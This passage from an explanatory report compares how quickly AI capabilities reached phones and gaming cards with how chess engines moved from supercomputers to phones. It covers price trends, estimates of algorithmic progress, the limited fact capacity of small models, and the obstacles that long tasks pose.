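where s is the model's score as a fraction and t is the date. The value of c shows how fast the price falls when the score stays the same. Their main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

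To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the researchers repeated the calculation for open-weight models. Many companies can offer the same open model, so competition should already keep its price close to the cost of running it. They then removed the effect of falling hardware costs, which they estimated at 30% a year. If the price falls 4.6-fold in a year, it would have fallen 3.2-fold (4.6 × 0.7) without the cheaper hardware.

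| Test | All models | Open models | Open models, hardware removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| Software engineering | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | Too little data | Too little data |

Each figure shows how many times cheaper it became to reach a given score in a year, with a 90% confidence interval. The paper puts the overall fall in price at a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and the part due to algorithms at a factor of about 3.

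On GPQA Diamond, the three contributions multiply roughly as

5.3 ≈ 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.4 (hardware) × 1.2 (competition and the rest)

Algorithms account for about 70% of the fall, measured in doublings. Their share is about 48% for competition mathematics, because the last factor is 2.5 instead of 1.2. For comparison, software's share was 63% in Hippke's test of two Stockfish versions. The last factor may also include algorithms that only closed developers have, so competition could matter less than these figures suggest.

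The estimates depend heavily on which models they include. When the sample included every open model, not only those offering the best value for money, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 1.2-fold a year, slightly less than the gain from hardware alone. Prices also fell much faster for the highest range of scores (31-fold a year) than for the lowest (1.7-fold).

Comparisons between individual pairs of models vary even more. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2, a 2.5-fold difference. The figures for another pair differed 45-fold, at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was released five months later.

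Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a whole test on new models had stayed level or risen even as computation got cheaper, because developers spent the savings on larger models and longer reasoning.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Prices mainly reflect inference compute, which corresponds to the compute a game-playing AI uses during play. Most estimates of algorithmic progress in language models instead measure how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on regulating advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 for the factor by which it falls each year.

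One estimate near the lower end comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who developed the method behind Epoch's index. They describe a model's capability, C, as

C = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. They then calculated how much b had risen each year among frontier models. With the average k of 0.168 and a yearly rise of 0.297, the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of

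e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result changes a great deal with the family of models used to find k:

| Model family | k | Yearly fall in training compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2–10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1–10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7–50 |

If extra compute brings little benefit, better algorithms must explain more of the progress. Each family contained only four models, and Ho and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 gives such a different result.

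The 60-fold estimate instead measures how quickly other developers catch up, because it tracks the smallest amount of training compute with which any model has reached a given score. It includes models known to come from distillation, which Ho and colleagues left out, but it doesn't count the compute that went into the larger models those distilled models learned from. It also counts reasoning models' lower training compute as a saving, even when they reach their scores by using more inference compute.

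Unusual models can also skew catch-up estimates. If the first model to reach a score used far more compute than necessary, the next one makes progress look very fast. The 60-fold figure is a weighted average across score levels, and the median from the same data is 16-fold.

Some improvements only help at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the estimated efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes: the switch to transformers from an older type of network, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save more compute at larger budgets, and the compute budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year. A developer with a small, fixed budget would have seen much slower progress than the headline rates suggest. Christiano raised the same problem for chess.

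None of these rates directly predicts when a model will fit on a phone, because a model can take less compute to train and still have too many parameters. Developers have made small models better partly by training them for longer. Epoch reports that the amount of training data per parameter in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models use about 20 times as much data per parameter as an influential 2022 study recommended for making the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. As in Jones's experiments with Hex, extra training compute reduces the compute needed to run a program at a given level of performance.

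Epoch also credits distillation, larger training runs for open models and better graphics cards. Moving from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 alone raised Epoch's limit on model size from 28 to 40 billion parameters.

### How does this compare with Deep Blue?

The table compares the chess case with two cases from general AI. In June 2024, Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, had a slightly higher LMArena rating than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (1286 against 1275).

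| Level of performance | First reached | On a smaller machine | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue's chess strength | Supercomputer, 1997 | Phone, 2009 | About 12 years |
| GPT-4's LMArena rating | Data centre, June 2023 | Gaming card, June 2024 | 1 year |
| o1's score on GPQA Diamond | Data centre, December 2024 | Phone, August 2026 | At most 20 months |

General AI had a much smaller hardware gap to close than game-playing AI. Deep Blue probably searched about 10,000 times as many positions per second as the 2009 phone. Epoch's data list GPT-4 at an unofficial 1.8 trillion parameters, 67 times as many as Gemma 2. Deep Blue also used all its chess chips for one game, whereas a data centre shares its thousands of chips among many users, and each answer uses only a small part of them.

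The phone that played chess in Buenos Aires in 2009 had to play complete games under the tournament's time limits, against opponents who would exploit any weakness. The AI models that ran on phones in 2026 got their best scores without a time limit. Gemma 2 matched GPT-4 in users' votes, and Qwen3.5 9B beat o1's score on one set of multiple-choice questions, but neither result means that the small model could replace the large one in everything people used it for.

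Developers could train small AI models on the outputs of larger ones, an advantage the 2009 chess program didn't have. Stockfish's developers later used Leela's evaluations in much the same way.

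## Which differences between games and general tasks could break the pattern?

On standard tests, general AI models have reached phones and gaming cards faster than championship chess did. But chess, Go and poker differ from most work in ways that could keep other abilities in data centres. Two of these differences have strong evidence: small models can't store many facts, and phones are too slow for long tasks. The table ranks seven differences by the strength of the evidence that they are obstacles.

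| Rank | Difference | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Games need few stored facts | Strong, from experiments and from tests of real models |
| 2 | Game programs don't need long answers | Strong for today's phones, uncertain for later ones |
| 3 | A game program does only one thing | Strong in chess, but general models can use specialised programs |
| 4 | The human champion is a fixed opponent | Sound for contests, irrelevant to many other uses |
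| 5 | Games have exact rules and a clear winner | Mixed, because some other fields also allow automatic checks |
| 6 | Chess may be an untypical case | Plausible, with little direct evidence |
| 7 | Neural networks lose more on slow processors | Weak |

### Small models can't hold many facts

The rules of chess fit on a page, and Braun's probably superhuman chess network has only 6.32 million parameters. Engines can look up openings and endgames in stored tables, but Hippke notes in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that these usually have little influence on strength. A general assistant, however, has to know about laws, medicines, places and people.

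Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a language model can memorise. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a birth date, a university, an employer and other details, and trained models of different sizes on the biographies. Because they had chosen the details at random, they could calculate how much information a model must have stored to reproduce them. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

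Rounding the finished model's parameters to 8 bits cost no capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits, the usual precision on phones, cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. A phone with 4 GB of memory free for parameters therefore has this choice:

| Precision | Parameters that fit | Capacity for facts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 4 billion | 8 billion bits |
| 4 bits | 8 billion | 5.6 billion bits |

The 4-bit model has twice as many parameters but can store 30% fewer facts. Developers probably accept this because the extra parameters help with other skills. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one rounding method, and other methods may lose less.

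"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model at 8-bit precision could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain together. That figure assumes training text that contains only useful facts and repeats them often. When seven eighths of the text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special symbol reduced the loss to a factor of two.

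Real models of a given size have hardly improved at storing facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as the year when an institution opened, and found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of a model's size. Among 100 open-weight models with known release dates, newer models knew little more than older ones of the same size. Accuracy rose by about 1.6 percentage points a year (95% interval −0.5 to +4.0), compared with the roughly 15 points expected if facts could be compressed as quickly as reasoning skills. A mixture of experts doesn't avoid the problem, because a model's total number of parameters predicted its knowledge better than the number it uses for each token.

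In Artificial Analysis' phone tests of August 2026, Ornith-1.0-9B recalled the most facts, but it got 15% of the questions right. Some models also invented answers instead of declining to respond. On a scale where 100% means never inventing an answer, one version of Qwen3.5 9B scored 1%, while the smaller LFM2.5-2.6B scored 79% because it usually declined.

But a small model can look facts up. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also finds that the number of facts a model can memorize grows in proportion to its size, so it recommends supplying models with outside information. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or roughly 27 GB of plain text at six bytes per word, which fits in the storage of many phones. The best phone models are fairly good at using tools, scoring 76% and 77% on the test of that skill.

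Looking things up reduces a small model's disadvantage but does not remove it. It works best for direct questions. A doctor who hears a list of symptoms has to think of a rare disease before checking it, and a model that has never stored the disease may fail to search for it. Processing the retrieved text also takes time. On an iPhone 17 Pro, Nanbeige4.2-3B took 21 seconds to process 1,024 tokens and generate 256.

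### Long tasks on slow phones

A chess engine on a phone can find a superhuman move in about a second and then forget most of its search. A general model with a long task has to write thousands of tokens and keep them in its working memory. Artificial Analysis gives an output speed of 55 tokens per second on the iPhone 17 Pro, at which a 64,000-token answer takes

64,000 / 55 = 1,164 seconds, or about 19 minutes

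A job that needed 20 answers of about 64,000 tokens each would take six and a half hours. At Nanbeige4.2-3B's slower speed of 14 tokens per second, one answer would take 76 minutes. The phone couldn't actually produce an answer this long, because the working record for that many tokens doesn't fit in its memory.

On short questions, this limit costs little. Artificial Analysis ran the phone models on other hardware with limits of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens:

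| Model | Average score, 16,000 tokens | Average score, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ling 3.0 Tiny | 59 | 66 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 65 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 64 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (reasoning) | 61 | 64 |

Long tasks are a different matter. Small models score near zero on tests that require many steps, and a faster phone alone wouldn't change that. One likely reason is that errors add up. Suppose that one uncorrected error ruins a task:

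| Chance of getting each step right | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

On a test of single steps, a model that gets 95% of steps right looks nearly as good as one that gets 99% right, but it almost never finishes a 100-step task. Real agents can notice and correct some of their errors, so the difference between the two models on long tasks should be smaller in practice.

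Better software could shorten the wait. Qwen3.5 9B wrote 74.5 million tokens to complete all the tests, 14 times as many as the 5.2 million written by Gemma 4 E4B, which scored within two points of it. Chess engines similarly came to examine fewer positions. Phones can't handle long tasks in 2026, but the evidence doesn't show that this limit will last.

### What generality costs in chess

Stockfish can be small partly because it does nothing but play chess. A general model has to use the same parameters to write letters, translate and program. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had general models play 32 games each against eight chess engines of different strengths. They put the results on the rating scale of the website Lichess:

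| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |
| Stockfish, 10 positions per move | 1978 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Stockfish, 100 positions per move | 2085 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| Stockfish, 1,000 positions per move | 2597 |
| Stockfish, 3,000 positions per move | 2838 |

A recent phone can search 3,000 positions in a few thousandths of a second. A game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15. By the Elo formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 2.5% against Stockfish searching 3,000 positions. The ratings are imprecise after 32 games, but the gap of more than 600 points is too large to be luck.

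The general models of autumn 2026 are not much stronger. A hobbyist leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, gives these figures:

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | $0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | At least $1.58 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | About $2.09 |

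The site rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2178, close to the rating from Bhaskar and colleagues, but it rates GPT-5.6 Sol at 1587, nearly 500 points below theirs. The gap could come from different prompts or from the site's rule that a model forfeits the game if it tries a second illegal move in the same turn. Neither source rates any general model near Stockfish.

Language models' chess skill has not closely followed their general ability. On the same leaderboard, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, is rated 1643, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4, from the same year, is rated 6, while a program that picks legal moves at random is rated 400. GPT-4's rating is probably this low because 13% of its first attempts at a move were illegal.

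Success at one game doesn't guarantee success at another either. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments between ten leading models of early 2026, which played without tools. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at chess but lost 15 big blinds per 100 hands at poker. GPT-5.2 won 47 big blinds per 100 hands, more than any other model, but its chess rating implies it would score only about 10% against Gemini 3 Pro.

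General models are improving at chess from a very low base. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only OpenAI's o3 outplayed the average Chess.com user, who was rated 611. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* contrasts Stockfish's search of millions of positions per second with language models' reliance on pattern recognition. But the lack of search explains only part of the gap. A Leela network with 240 million parameters is rated 2987 without search, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), which takes the figure from the paper by Bhaskar and colleagues. That network is far smaller than any frontier model, but its developers trained it only for chess.

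Bhaskar and colleagues connected this network to a language model with 3 billion parameters. The combined model, Queen, explains its moves in words and reached a rating of 2697, close to the median Lichess grandmaster's 2730. When they removed the chess network from an early version of Queen, its rating fell from 1782 to 514 and it lost every game, so most of that version's strength came from the chess network. Novaknown's headline exaggerates the effect by comparing 514 with the finished model's 2697.

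A general model could send each chess position to Stockfish instead of working out the move itself, and a phone has room for both programs. Generality therefore requires extra computing power only for tasks that have no specialised program, which include most office work.

### Contests against larger machines

Once phones had passed the best humans at chess, they stayed ahead. But in many real contests, the skill needed to win can rise, because opponents can also buy better computers and install better software.

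Competition between chess engines works this way. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that replacing Leela's older type of network with a transformer of about the same size made the engine more than 100 points stronger. Stockfish had gained about 46 points in similar tests over the fourteen months between versions 16 and 17. With the new networks, Leela beat Stockfish in a cup final and won two other events. Stockfish's developers test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year on thousands of processor cores. The resulting software is free for phone owners, but also for everyone with a larger machine.

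A simple model shows why a phone might never catch up. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* discusses an OpenAI chart in which o1's accuracy on mathematics problems rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the compute it uses. If performance in general follows

performance = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

then a server with 1,000 times a phone's compute is ahead by 3b. When both become 100 times faster, each gains 2b and the server's lead is still 3b. The phone will eventually reach any fixed standard, but it will not overtake a server that improves at the same rate.

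How much that lead matters depends on the contest. In chess, it matters less as more games end in draws, but computer security may have no similar limit, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender's model missed.

Many useful tasks aren't contests. A good translation of a letter is just as useful even if a server could produce a slightly better one. Abilities can still reach phones as the standard rises, and they become less valuable only where someone with a larger machine is competing.

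### Tasks without a clear winner

A Go program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won each one. A model can't produce unlimited reliable training data for business plans or legal advice, because no rule determines whether they are good.

Queen's training illustrates the problem. In each round, the model explained a position and the positions after three promising moves. The researchers used Stockfish to find its mistakes, and another language model to combine the explanations into a better one for the original position. They then trained Queen on the results. Seven rounds raised its rating from 1782 to 2697. Stockfish could check the moves but not the prose, and the prose was weaker:

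| Model | Chess rating | Use of chess concepts (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2697 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 3.61 |

Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that false descriptions passed from one round of training to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the explanations and may have rated its own too highly, but it also rated Gemini's above Queen's.

As in games, a computer can check work in mathematics and programming automatically, by verifying a proof or running tests on a program. Progress in both fields has been fast. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which fits on a phone, solved 96% of a set of competition mathematics problems.

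The lack of a clear winner also matters less for small models than for the first model to reach a new level, because a small model can learn from a larger one's outputs. In Epoch AI's 2025 study, models that can run on gaming cards were only about a year behind the frontier, even on LMArena, where users judge the answers.

### Is chess a typical case?

When Christiano proposed using chess to study software progress, a commenter objected that chess is far from typical. People have worked on it for an unusually long time, which suggests that progress was unusually slow. Progress in chess is also easy to measure because it has been steady, and researchers who choose chess for that reason will miss fields with sudden breakthroughs. The commenter argued that chess programs had advanced through many narrow tricks, whereas in other fields either hardware brought nearly all the progress or a single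 paper cut the necessary computation by 20 orders of magnitude.

Christiano agreed that progress on board games began early because they had an obvious simple method to start with. But Christiano thought that the consistent measure of strength mostly makes the data cleaner, and that machine learning also advances through many small improvements. Christiano knew of very few leaps of 20 orders of magnitude on problems people already cared about, because researchers had usually found the breakthrough before the problem mattered.

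Christiano's broader answer was to study several fields and see whether doubling the research effort doubles performance. If it does in several of them, neural networks are more likely to behave the same way. If that result is rare, a few years of such progress in AI are weaker evidence that it will continue. Grace's survey of six fields is a start, though its results varied widely.

Game-playing AI itself has not always improved steadily. In Go, even the single-machine version of AlphaGo was 961 rating points stronger than the best rival program. The possibility of uneven progress is a good reason not to apply the rate of progress in chess to general AI, but it doesn't show that general abilities will take longer to reach small machines, because a sudden breakthrough could also make them arrive sooner.

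### Neural networks on slow processors

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Leela needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach the same rating on a 1990s PC. Hippke later added that neural engines gain slightly more from faster hardware and lose more on slower hardware. The same might be true of neural networks in general, because they need a certain amount of memory. If so, older computers would be less useful for running new AI models than the record of classical chess engines suggests.

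However, the measured penalty was only one doubling of computation, far less than better chess software had saved. Leela's networks also suit graphics cards, which the old PCs lacked, whereas Nasu designed NNUE for ordinary processors.

Large networks can also play well on weak machines. Another commenter on Christiano's question reported that KataGo, running on one processor core and examining one position per move, is ranked 5 dan, a strong amateur level, on an online Go server. According to the commenter, older programs couldn't reach that rank even on large computing clusters.

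Language models save computation in ways similar to NNUE. They reuse stored results for earlier text instead of recalculating them for every new token, and mixture-of-experts models use only part of their network for each token. But the phone still has to hold the whole model in memory. If it doesn't have enough, the model may not run at all, whereas a slow processor only delays the answer.
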